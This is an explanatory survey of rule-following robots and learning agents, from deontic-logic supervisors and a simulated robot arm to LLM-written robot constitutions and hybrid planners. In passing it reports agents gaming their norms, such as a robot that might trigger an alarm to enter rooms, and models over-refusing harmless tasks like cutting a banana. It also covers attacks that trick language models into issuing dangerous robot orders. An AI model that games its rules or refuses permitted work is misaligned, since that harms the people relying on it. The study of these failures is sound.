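The arm's legal software descends from a 2021 system that Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues describe in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They started with a program that had learned to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. Pac-Man normally earns 200 points for eating a ghost after a "power pellet" has made the ghosts vulnerable, but the researchers forbade eating ghosts.

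At each step, the supervisor turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts. A theorem prover works out which moves would break a rule, the supervisor removes them, and the learned program picks the best remaining move. Eating a ghost isn't itself a move, so extra rules define which moves count as eating one. For example, if a vulnerable ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it.

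When every move breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each move by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows the moves with the highest score. The score doesn't account for how serious a violation is, so a move with one grave violation ranks above a move with two trivial ones, other things being equal.

The table shows results for a version of the program that had learned to hunt ghosts, with 100 games in each row.

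| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 | 0.88 |

The supervisor clearly changed what the program did without retraining. The last rule may not have helped, because violations fell only from one ghost eaten in 100 games to none, which could easily be chance. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule because Pac-Man could get trapped in a corner, or could eat a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move. In the second case, the ghost isn't yet vulnerable when the supervisor checks the move, so the ban doesn't apply.

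### Learning the rules in advance

A supervisor that only filters actions can let an agent reach a point where it can't continue without breaking a rule. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose route runs through a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, but if the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had learned the rules beforehand would have taken another route. For this reason, Neufeld (2022) had already used the supervisor during training in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, to decide when to punish the agent.

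That method failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test game, a merchant collects goods to sell at a market. It must avoid areas with bandits, and if bandits attack it there, it must give up its goods. Entering such an area already broke a rule, and the punishment was the same for one violation as for two, so the merchant fought the bandits and kept the goods. The 2024 version counts violations, so the merchant gives up its goods.

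Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, replaced the theorem prover with automata that trigger penalties. They first showed why rewarding obedience at every step can backfire. In a small example, the reward had to exceed about 103 points to make the merchant obey a ban on cutting wood, but stay below about 60 to keep it from lingering among the bandits to collect more rewards. They instead penalised violations, and by trial and error settled on 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up the goods. The trained merchant avoided one dangerous area and gave up its goods in the other, which it couldn't avoid.

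More recent papers connect the rules to the learner in different ways. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) infers obligations from default rules and identifies each one with the sequences of actions that would fulfil it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the agent's mission separate from its norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trains agents under advisers that weigh arguments for and against applying a norm. He also studies "norm avoidance", in which a learner gets around its norms, such as by bringing about an exception itself. For example, a hospital robot that may enter any room during an emergency might learn to set off the alarm to gain entry.

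### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in defeasible deontic logic has three parts, $(\mathcal{F}, R, >)$. $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of facts, $R$ is a set of rules, and $>$ lists which rules beat which others. The rules use this notation:

- $a_1,\dots,a_n \to c$ is a strict rule. If all the conditions hold, so does $c$, without exception.
- $a_1,\dots,a_n \Rightarrow c$ is a defeasible rule. If the conditions hold, $c$ follows unless a conflicting rule prevents it.
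- $\Rightarrow_O c$ means that the conclusion is a duty to make $c$ true, and $\Rightarrow_P c$ means that it is a permission.
- $b_1 \otimes b_2 \otimes \dots$ is a list of fallback duties. The robot ought to achieve $b_1$. If the facts show that it hasn't, it ought to achieve $b_2$, and so on.

To prove a duty by defeasible rules, the program needs a rule for it whose conditions all hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule whose conditions hold. If two conflicting rules both apply and neither is stronger, the program accepts neither conclusion. This prevents the contradiction that the room rule produced in classical logic during an emergency.

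The arm works on a grid of three by three cells. The centre cell, number 4, is off limits, and a coloured sign shows whether the cube has authorisation to go there. These are the most important of the twelve rules:

| Rule | In the logic | In English |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | $\mathit{cube} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{in\_cell}(4)$ | The cube must not be in the centre cell |
| R3 | $\mathit{sign}(\mathit{red}) \Rightarrow_O \mathit{in\_cell}(4)$ | If the sign is red, the cube must be in the centre cell |
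| R4 | $\mathit{sign}(\mathit{green}) \Rightarrow_P \mathit{in\_cell}(4)$ | If the sign is green, the cube may be in the centre cell |
| R5 | $\mathit{sign}(\mathit{yellow}) \Rightarrow_O \mathit{in\_yellow\_cell}$ | If the sign is yellow, the cube must go to a yellow cell |
| R9 | $[P]\mathit{in\_cell}(4),\,[P]\neg\mathit{in\_cell}(4) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{moving}$ | If the cube may be in the centre and may also be out of it, it must not move |
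| R10 | $\mathit{cube} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{in\_cell}(4) \otimes \mathit{exit\_cell}(4)$ | The cube must not be in the centre cell, and if it is, it must leave |

R4 has priority over both R2 and R10. The yellow cells act as checkpoints. When the cube reaches one, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far and red if it hasn't.

Suppose the sign is green. The program reaches its verdict on the centre cell as follows:

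1. R2 and R10 both apply, because there is a cube, and both support a ban.
2. R4 also applies, because the sign is green, and it supports a permission.
3. R4 is stronger than R2 and R10, so the program rejects the ban and concludes that the cube may enter.

R4 needs priority over both R2 and R10 because R10 repeats R2's ban. If an author forgot to give R4 priority over R10, the two rules would block each other, and the program could prove neither the ban nor the explicit permission.

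Now suppose the cube slips into the centre while the sign is yellow:

1. R4 doesn't apply, so nothing defeats R2 and R10. The cube ought not to be in the centre cell.
2. The facts include $\mathit{in\_cell}(4)$, so the cube has violated this duty.
3. R10 moves to its fallback. The cube ought to leave the centre cell.

The software then makes the nearest legal cell the arm's new goal. The original ban and the duty to leave can both hold, so the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox doesn't arise. The violation still has a lasting effect, because the sign will turn red when the cube checks in, no matter how quickly it left the centre.

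A red sign stops the arm indirectly. R3 requires the cube to be in the forbidden centre cell, which conflicts with R2. On Waldner and colleagues' account, this conflict leaves the cube permitted both to be in the centre and to be out of it, and R9 then requires the arm to stop. A reader could not tell from R3 alone that a red sign means "stop". If a later author tried to fix the conflict by ranking R3 above both R2 and R10, a red sign would require the cube to go into the centre.

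### The cost of a verdict

This logic is attractive for robots because it is fast. A program can compute all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size, which is the number of rules plus the number of atom occurrences in them. Reasoning in standard deontic logic can take exponential time, and reasoning in the first-order logic behind the hospital robots may never finish.

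The speed comes from a restricted language. A rule's conclusion can be a single atom, its negation or a list of fallbacks, but not a choice between alternatives. A duty to "knock or ring" therefore needs an extra atom, such as *announce*, and separate rules under which knocking and ringing each count as announcing. Either action fulfils the duty, so neither is obligatory by itself. The 2021 supervisor couldn't handle such duties because it checked only for forbidden actions. Neufeld's 2024 version instead checks whether the duty to announce remains unfulfilled after each possible action.

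The arm runs the logic on a program from Governatori's *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (2024), which uses answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, but the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push. At that rate, a robot with 30 seconds to leave a room could plan only two movements.

### From camera image to plan

Most of those 12.5 seconds go into predicting what different pushes would do. For each push, the software goes through these steps:

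1. A camera supplies a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the arm reports the state of its joints. The planner doesn't receive the cube's true position.
2. A neural network called a world model compresses this input into a list of numbers, known as a latent state. Given a possible push, it predicts the next latent state.
3. Probes, which are small trained programs, read the cube's position and the colour of the sign from the latent state.
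4. These readings become atoms such as $\mathit{in\_cell}(4)$, and the legal program derives a verdict from them.
5. The planner grows a tree of possible pushes by random sampling, up to three pushes deep. It marks every push that the probes predict will put the cube in an illegal position.
6. The arm makes the first push of the chosen plan, and the process starts again.

The legal check therefore applies to the cube's expected position after a push. Pac-Man's supervisor checked the ghost's state before the move, so it missed the case where the ghost became vulnerable and was eaten in the same move.

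Waldner and colleagues compared three agents, which differ only in what they do with a marked push.

| Agent | Name in the paper | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | Realistic | Ignores the marks and picks the plan that ends nearest the goal |
| Pricing | Deviant | Adds a penalty for each marked push |
| Pruning | Social | Removes marked pushes from the tree and takes the first remaining plan that reaches the goal |

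The pricing agent minimises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \sum_{u \in \tau} v(u),$$

where $J(\tau)$ is the cube's distance from the goal at the end of plan $\tau$, and $v(u)$ is 1 for a marked push and 0 for any other. The price $\lambda$ is 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell. If one illegal push would bring the cube 10 centimetres closer to the goal than the best legal plan, the agent makes it. This is the same trade that a finite penalty allowed the car in the blocked lane. The pruning agent treats the law as a hard constraint.

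### How often the agents obeyed

The test had eight tasks. In each, the cube started in an outer cell and had to reach the cell directly opposite, so the shortest route went through the centre. Waldner and colleagues ran 50 variations of each task, or 400 runs per agent. A run counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

The pruning agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, compared with about 11% for the unregulated agent. It reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, whereas the unregulated agent almost always did. Much of this shortfall comes from the law itself, because a cube that has entered the centre illegally gets a red sign at the checkpoint and has to stop. The pricing agent reached the goal in 95.8% of runs, but it kept the cube out of the centre, as the law required, in only about 45%.

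The sign also changed the pruning agent's behaviour during a run. When the cube was outside the centre, the next push moved it into the centre 7.4% of the time if entry was illegal and 53.5% of the time if the sign was green. The law is the more likely cause, because the unregulated agent showed the opposite pattern, with 72.7% when entry was illegal and 35.6% when the sign was green. The cube's position might explain some of the difference, since the sign turns green only after a visit to a yellow cell.

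### False atoms

The agent broke the law in more than a third of runs, even though it is meant to remove every illegal push. When Waldner and colleagues ran the same planner with the cube's true position from the simulator instead of the probes' readings, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs. They attribute the difference of 28.3 percentage points to what they call the grounding isomorphism gap, in which errors in perception and prediction give the legal program false atoms.

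On average, the predicted position was 3.1 centimetres from the true one, which is more than the cube's margin within a cell. The cube is 9 centimetres wide and a cell is 13.3, so a cube in the exact middle of a cell next to the centre has just over 2 centimetres to spare on each side. Half the errors were below 1.9 centimetres, but one in a hundred was 19 centimetres or more, which is more than the width of a cell.

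False atoms also wrongly triggered the fallback duty. For the pruning agent, the program inferred 129 times that the cube had to leave the centre cell, but in 68 of those cases (53%) the cube wasn't there. The arm then had to interrupt its task to repair a violation that had never happened. The abidance score doesn't capture these false alarms because they break no law. A hospital robot with the same fault might abandon a delivery in the corridor because it wrongly inferred that it was trespassing.

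The researchers could count these mistakes by comparing the software's log with the cube's actual position in the simulator. The log records each decision with the rule that fired, the atoms behind it and the verdict. On a ward, the log would show that the robot left because *in room* was true, but someone would need other evidence, such as footage from a ceiling camera, to discover that *in room* was false.

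A safety margin helped a great deal. When the planner treated the cube as larger by a margin of 4 centimetres, the pruning agent obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs and also reached the goal more often. On a grid this small, though, a margin large enough to cover the 19-centimetre errors would leave the cube no legal route. Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, the statistical method the translator ConformalNL2LTL used to decide when to ask for help.

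The comparison with true positions does not show how much of the 28.3-point difference comes from the probes misreading the latent state and how much comes from the world model mispredicting what a push will do. An engineer would need to separate the two errors to know which part to improve.

### Four readings of one rule

Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what "in the centre cell" means. The rule might apply to the midpoint of the cube or to any part of it, and it might apply only where the cube comes to rest or also along the way. Sports rules also have to specify how much of an object counts. In football the whole ball must cross the line for a goal, while in tennis a ball that touches the line is in.

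Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap, meaning that one legal conclusion has several faithful translations into geometry. They rescored their runs under four readings of R2. The table shows how often each agent complied.

| What must stay out of the centre cell | Unregulated | Pricing | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint, when it is at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
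| The cube's midpoint, along its whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Every part of the cube, when it is at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Every part of the cube, along its whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

The same behaviour by the pruning agent counts as 97.8% or 65.5% lawful, depending on the interpretation. A manufacturer could advertise the higher figure without misreporting any runs.

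The last two rows also show that many violations happened during pushes. In about 18% of the pruning agent's runs, the cube was legal every time it came to rest but clipped the centre cell while moving. The planner considers only the positions at rest, so it misses violations between time steps, as do the planners that Matni and colleagues describe.

These figures come from rescoring old runs. If the planner had enforced the midpoint reading, it would have pushed the cube closer to the centre cell, and perception errors might then have put the midpoint over the line more often. A legislator therefore can't use the table to predict how well the robot would comply with a law drafted that way.

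Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule should come with the geometric definition its drafters had in mind. This would at least let a court see who chose the definition. The right definition depends on the rule's purpose. If the centre cell were wet paint, any contact would matter, but if it were a parking space for the cube, the midpoint might be enough.

### A new rule in the middle of a run

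In another experiment, the researchers added a rule while the arm was working. At the third time step they turned the sign white and inserted R11, which requires the cube to return to its starting cell whenever the sign is white. They didn't have to edit any of the other rules.

The cube was in the centre when the sign changed in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, the sign had been green, so the cube was there lawfully until the change made its presence a trespass. R10 then required it to leave, and in 114 of the 152 runs it was out by the next time step. It returned to its starting cell in 82.3% of all runs.

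The repair duty is useful here because the arm had done nothing wrong, and a rule that only forbids entry gives no guidance to a robot that entered legally and then lost its permission. The experiment also shows why the timing of an amendment matters. These cubes were in violation as soon as the sign changed, whereas a legislator would normally give people time to comply.

### What the experiment leaves untested

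The study took place entirely in simulation, with one cube, one forbidden cell and twelve rules that the researchers wrote for it. They locked the cube's rotation to simplify the engineering, so the probes never had to estimate its angle. The simulator also changed the sign according to the cube's true position, so the authority granting permission never made a mistake. Waldner and colleagues expect a further gap when the software controls a physical arm.

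The paper doesn't compare the logic with a simpler filter. On this grid, a program with a few "if" statements could check the colour of the sign and forbid the centre cell. The case for defeasible logic rests on larger, changing sets of rules, where an author can add an exception without rewriting the rest. Inserting R11 gives some support for this, but it is only one additional rule, and a traffic code has many more.

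### The room rule with priorities

For a hospital robot and any room $x$, the room rule might look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{W1:}\quad & \mathit{room}(x) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{in}(x) \otimes \mathit{out30}(x) \otimes \mathit{callNurse}(x)\\
\text{W2:}\quad & \mathit{consent}(x) \Rightarrow_P \mathit{in}(x)\\
\text{W3:}\quad & \mathit{emergency}(x) \Rightarrow_P \mathit{in}(x)\\
& \text{W2} > \text{W1}, \qquad \text{W3} > \text{W1}
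\end{aligned}$$

W1 requires the robot to stay out of the room. If it is inside, it must leave within 30 seconds, and if it misses that deadline, it must call a nurse. It still has to leave after calling, because the original duty to be outside remains in force. Consent or an emergency permits the robot to enter but doesn't require it to. To let the robot enter during a fire, a nurse could write one more permission and give it priority over W1.

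As with the governor, the robot stays out if the facts include neither consent nor an emergency.

Unlike the ward's policy, which restricts entering the room, W1 restricts being in it. If a patient withdraws her consent, W2 stops applying and the robot has to leave, as most nurses would want. But W2 also stops applying when staff switch off an alarm, so a robot holding equipment for the resuscitation team would have 30 seconds to get out. To follow the policy literally, an author would need an atom for wrongful entry and another program to record whether the robot had permission when it came in.

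The arm's version of the logic has no clock either, so that program would also have to time the 30 seconds and report whether the robot met the deadline.

Finally, someone has to define $\mathit{in}(x)$. A robot might stop with its wheels in the corridor and reach through the doorway with a tray. If the rule is meant to keep the floor clear, the position of the wheels may be enough to determine whether the robot is in the room. If the rule is meant to protect privacy, the robot may already count as "in" the room when its camera can see the bed.

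## Written constitutions for robots run by language models

A language model can judge whether a robot reaching through a doorway is "in" the room, even if nobody has defined "in". Developers can therefore write the rules in plain English instead of a formal language and put them in the prompt of the model that plans or checks the robot's actions. Researchers call such a list of rules a robot constitution.

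Google DeepMind has worked on this longest. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system in which a large model looks at the robots' surroundings, proposes tasks and assigns them, so that the robots gather training data by themselves. The model also criticised its own proposals against a constitution. People wrote that constitution by hand and could not foresee every odd situation in an office or a kitchen. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues had a model write the rules instead. By "semantic safety" they mean common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves.

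### From a picture to a rule

The method starts with an ordinary picture and makes it dangerous:

1. The program takes a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, suggests a hazard, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator adds it to the picture.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture and writes good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the table.
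4. In the same step, it writes rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Repeating this produces thousands of rules with a lot of overlap. A merging program adds each rule to the constitution only if a language model judges that the constitution doesn't already cover it and that the rule creates no ethical conflict.

The researchers also used injury reports from a sample of about 100 American hospitals. From each report, a model generates an imagined scene from before the accident and a set of safer and riskier actions. For instance, a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway can put out warning signs or leave without doing so. Rules can be generated from these scenes too, but in the experiments the robot constitutions came only from pictures, and the injury reports supplied test questions.

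### Automatic amendment

A language model then invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, writes an amendment to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's first law could stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that saves a patient, so the amendment requires the robot to minimise harm.

Each amendment acts as an "unless" clause, and the text grows quickly as these accumulate. Over ten rounds, one constitution of 128 rules went from 12,520 characters, which a nurse could read during a coffee break, to 297,982, about the length of a short novel. The search for exceptions also gives a weaker guarantee than the solver that checks SLEEC rules, because a counterexample may exist even when the model fails to find one.

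### Agreement with human judgement

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which has questions about pictures, injuries and ethical dilemmas. Its validation set contains 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels recording whether people found an instruction undesirable. Their alignment score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the labels.

The model has to classify the instruction by whether it violates the constitution or, when there is no constitution, by whether it is undesirable. In a second, "adversary" test, the model is prompted to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution strictly. The table shows some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

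| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A short "good person" text, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure, the 84.3% in the last row, is the average of the two tests. In the normal test, the longest constitution scored only about four percentage points higher than no constitution, and a text of 929 characters scored slightly higher still. Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because the researchers acknowledge that the question about desirability is more ambiguous, which puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best score is probably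 partly due to luck.

Longer constitutions help more in the adversary test. A model can check a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without a concept of good, so swapping good and bad makes little difference. However, the test assumes that the corrupted model still follows its constitution, and an attacker who had taken over the model might remove the instruction to follow it.

The automatic steps didn't always help either. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%, and 128 rules picked at random scored 77.9%, better than the 128 merged rules.

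The scores also give little evidence of whether the model uses the picture. Sermanet and colleagues note that many of the generated instructions are plainly good or bad without it. They made a smaller set by hand with instructions that can be judged only with the picture, such as "place finger under this", but they list no human labels for that set.

### Bananas, eggs and door handles

In a live demonstration, a camera showed the model a table while a user asked whether various actions were allowed. The model correctly refused to allow a knife to be used on a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. It then cited the same rule to protect an egg. The researchers don't count this as a plain error, since some people object to eating eggs. The model also refused to allow cutting a banana, which it classed as a fragile item.

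The banana is a grounding error like the robot arm's, except that the false atom is a word in a sentence. Other failures come from the rules themselves. One generated rule forbids the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. Another tells it to "obtain consent before performing any actions", which would keep it from getting help for an unconscious patient. The home-care robot's designers made the same mistake in rules they wrote by hand.

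Attackers have tricked language models into giving robots dangerous orders. Sermanet and colleagues had a second model check such orders in seven driving scenes. It judged all seven correctly with an amended constitution of 24 rules, and did so again with no constitution and a prompt that made it reason step by step and warned it about tricks. Seven scenes are too few to show whether one method works better. A constitution can't help a robot that has been given false information about the world, so the researchers left out attacks that involved only text. A robot told to deliver a cake, for example, has no way to discover that the package is a bomb.

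### Gemini Robotics in 2026

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and questions about physical limits, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift. According to a summary in *ARC* (2026), the models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and the small models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones.

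Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses a reasoning model called ER 2 to talk to people and plan, and an action model to move the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 is significantly better than the previous version at following safety instructions and noticing people. They say that it stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

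The company ran these tests itself, and its terms of use are more cautious than its announcements. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. The newest release is Gemini Robotics 2.5, an action model from November 2026. Parada (2026) also claims better safety for this model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

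A benchmark from outside Google suggests that the strongest models now err mostly on the side of caution. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests models on single snapshots and on longer trajectories, and reports scores for "Harm", "Under" and "Over". These are presumably the percentages of responses that were harmful, too weak and too strong. On snapshots, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.0 for "Harm" and 49.2 for "Over", and GPT-6 Astra scores 0.4 and 41.7. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model built for robots, scores 24.8 for "Harm" on snapshots and 83.5 on trajectories. If the labels mean what they seem to, a hospital using a large model would have to worry about its robot refusing harmless errands, while a hospital using a small onboard model would face the more serious problem of harmful responses.

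### The room rule in the prompt

The room rule needs no translation here. The ward's three sentences go into the prompt as they are, and any nurse can read and change them. The model then has to decide:

- whether a mumble or "I suppose so" is consent, and who may give it
- whether a crash behind the door is an emergency or a dropped tray
- whether a gripper across the threshold counts as entering
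- whether the robot "entered wrongly" if it misheard the answer
- when the 30 seconds began and whether they are over, which it can't know unless other software supplies the time
- what to do if a visitor is blocking the way out.

Anyone writing a rule in one of the formal languages had to settle most of these questions in advance, often crudely. If a patient says "yes, but not while the doctor's here", no earlier version of the rule has an atom for that kind of consent. A language model may well understand her. It may also understand a handwritten infection warning on the door, although no rule mentions one.

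The drawback is that the text no longer has a fixed meaning. With Asimov's three laws in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched people's on 92.0% of the injury questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 87.6%. Both models were given the same laws, so they must have interpreted them differently in some cases. A hospital that approves a constitution is therefore approving it for use with one version of one model, and would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

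Even a single version of the model may give different answers in the same situation. Many systems pick each word partly at random, and a small change in the wording or the camera angle can change the decision in a close case. Nobody can check every possible input the way an engineer can check the six states of the room-rule automaton. Testing can show that violations are rare, but nobody can prove that the robot never enters without consent.

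Sermanet and colleagues ask the model to cite the rule it applied, which helps a reviewer see why the robot refused to cut the banana. But the explanation is also generated text, and it doesn't establish that the rule caused the verdict. The researchers intend their constitutions for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

### A language model above and a formal layer below

Some parts of the room rule need judgement and others need measurements of time or distance, so it makes sense to handle them separately. A language model can judge whether a task is appropriate, and a formal layer can then keep the robot within measurable limits while it carries out the task. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions against a constitution before they reach the robot's body, but they hadn't built the full system.

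*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) implements much of the lower half. A language model writes the plan, and other programs decide whether the robot may execute it. None of EvoPlan's three parts checks whether the task is a good idea, so a hospital would have to add a constitution check that runs before EvoPlan.

**The limits come from data.** Nukapotula and colleagues start with recordings of people driving robots along pavements, all of which they treat as acceptable. They create bad examples by altering the recordings, for instance by making the robot speed or crowd a pedestrian. A search then looks for a formula in signal temporal logic that accepts the originals and rejects the altered versions. The result is 17 conditions that must always hold, including

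$$G(\mathit{clearance}\ge 0.48)\quad\text{and}\quad G(\mathit{crowd}\ge 3\,\lor\,\mathit{clearance}\ge 0.6),$$

with distances in metres. The robot must keep 60 centimetres away from everything unless at least three people are around, in which case about 48 will do. Nobody wrote that exception.

**The plan has to pass a checker.** In EvoPlan, the language model proposes a list of actions, and a validator simulates them against a description of what each action requires and changes. If a step fails, the validator reports the missing condition and the model tries again. With an open model small enough to run locally, EvoPlan succeeded on 98.5% of 134 simulated household tasks. A classical planner does just as well when the goal and the actions use the same words. When the goal used the word "heated" and the actions used another word, the classical planner solved only 44% of the tasks, while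 EvoPlan still solved 98.5%.

**The limits apply during motion.** Nav2 turns each action into a series of points on the map. If these violate the formula, the robot doesn't move and the planner looks for another plan. The formula can also work as a shield for a policy that somebody else trained. It predicts a few steps ahead and replaces actions that would break a limit when a person or vehicle is close. In simulation, the shield had these effects:

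| Policy | Measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model, with rules learned from driving logs | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| | Red lights run | 13 | 3 |
| | Routes completed | 32 | 30 |
| Navigation policy with a memory | Runs that ended in a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| | Runs that succeeded | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Simpler policy without one | Runs that ended in a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
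| | Runs that succeeded | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The shield made the robots much safer while interfering little with their tasks, but a collision rate of 18.5% is still high. The formula itself is a mediocre detector. In recordings from the same simulator, it flagged 52% of the moments when a robot touched a person and 22% of the moments when it didn't.

The complete system ran five simulated factory missions among walking pedestrians and had one collision, when the robot met a dense group and could not find an acceptable new plan in time. The system also ran on a real wheeled robot in an office, but there a simple distance monitor triggered replanning in place of the learned formula. The office trial therefore provides evidence for the replanning loop but not for the learned limits.

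### Valid plans for the wrong goal

A hybrid can fail at the interface between its two parts. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a plausible reading of a goal can lead to an unsafe plan. The error may not show until several steps later, when the robot touches something.

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to clear a bedside table that has a patient's dentures on it, and the language model writes the goal as "nothing is on the table and everything from it is in the bin". The planner finds a valid plan, the validator accepts it, and the robot throws the dentures away while keeping a proper distance from everyone. Every formal check succeeds because the error is in the goal formula itself.

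EvoPlan is an example. When the goal and the actions use different words, the language model matches them in a single call, and a program rewrites the goal accordingly. The validator checks only the rewritten goal, so if the model matched "disinfected" with *rinse*, the validator would accept a plan that leaves a cup rinsed but still infectious.

The learned limits can also miss the intended meaning. Two of the 17 conditions require at least half a metre of clearance on the robot's left and on its right. If those distances are measured from the robot's sides, a robot half a metre wide could not go through a doorway narrower than 1.5 metres. The limits may describe polite behaviour on a pavement, but on a ward they would keep the robot out of many rooms, even if the patient had agreed.

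Kim and colleagues sort safety evidence into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results, which helps to show how much can be claimed for a hybrid. EvoPlan's validator formally guarantees only that the plan fits the description of the actions. The collision figures are empirical results from particular simulators. Neither covers the translation of the nurse's request into a formula, which a hospital would have to test separately.

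For the room rule, the language model could listen to the patient and set *consent* to true or false, while the automaton from the earlier section controls the doorway and counts the seconds. The patient could then answer in her own words, and the automaton would keep the robot out while *consent* was false, even if the model produced a reason to enter. But if the model mistakes "no, thank you" for "thank you", the automaton records a proper entry and never starts the 30-second countdown. The engineer would have to let the model correct its judgement after the robot is inside, and treat the correction as the discovery of a wrongful entry. The robot would also need an exit plan prepared in advance, because a new plan took the office robot a median of 18 seconds, which would leave 12 to drive to the door even if the model noticed its mistake at once.
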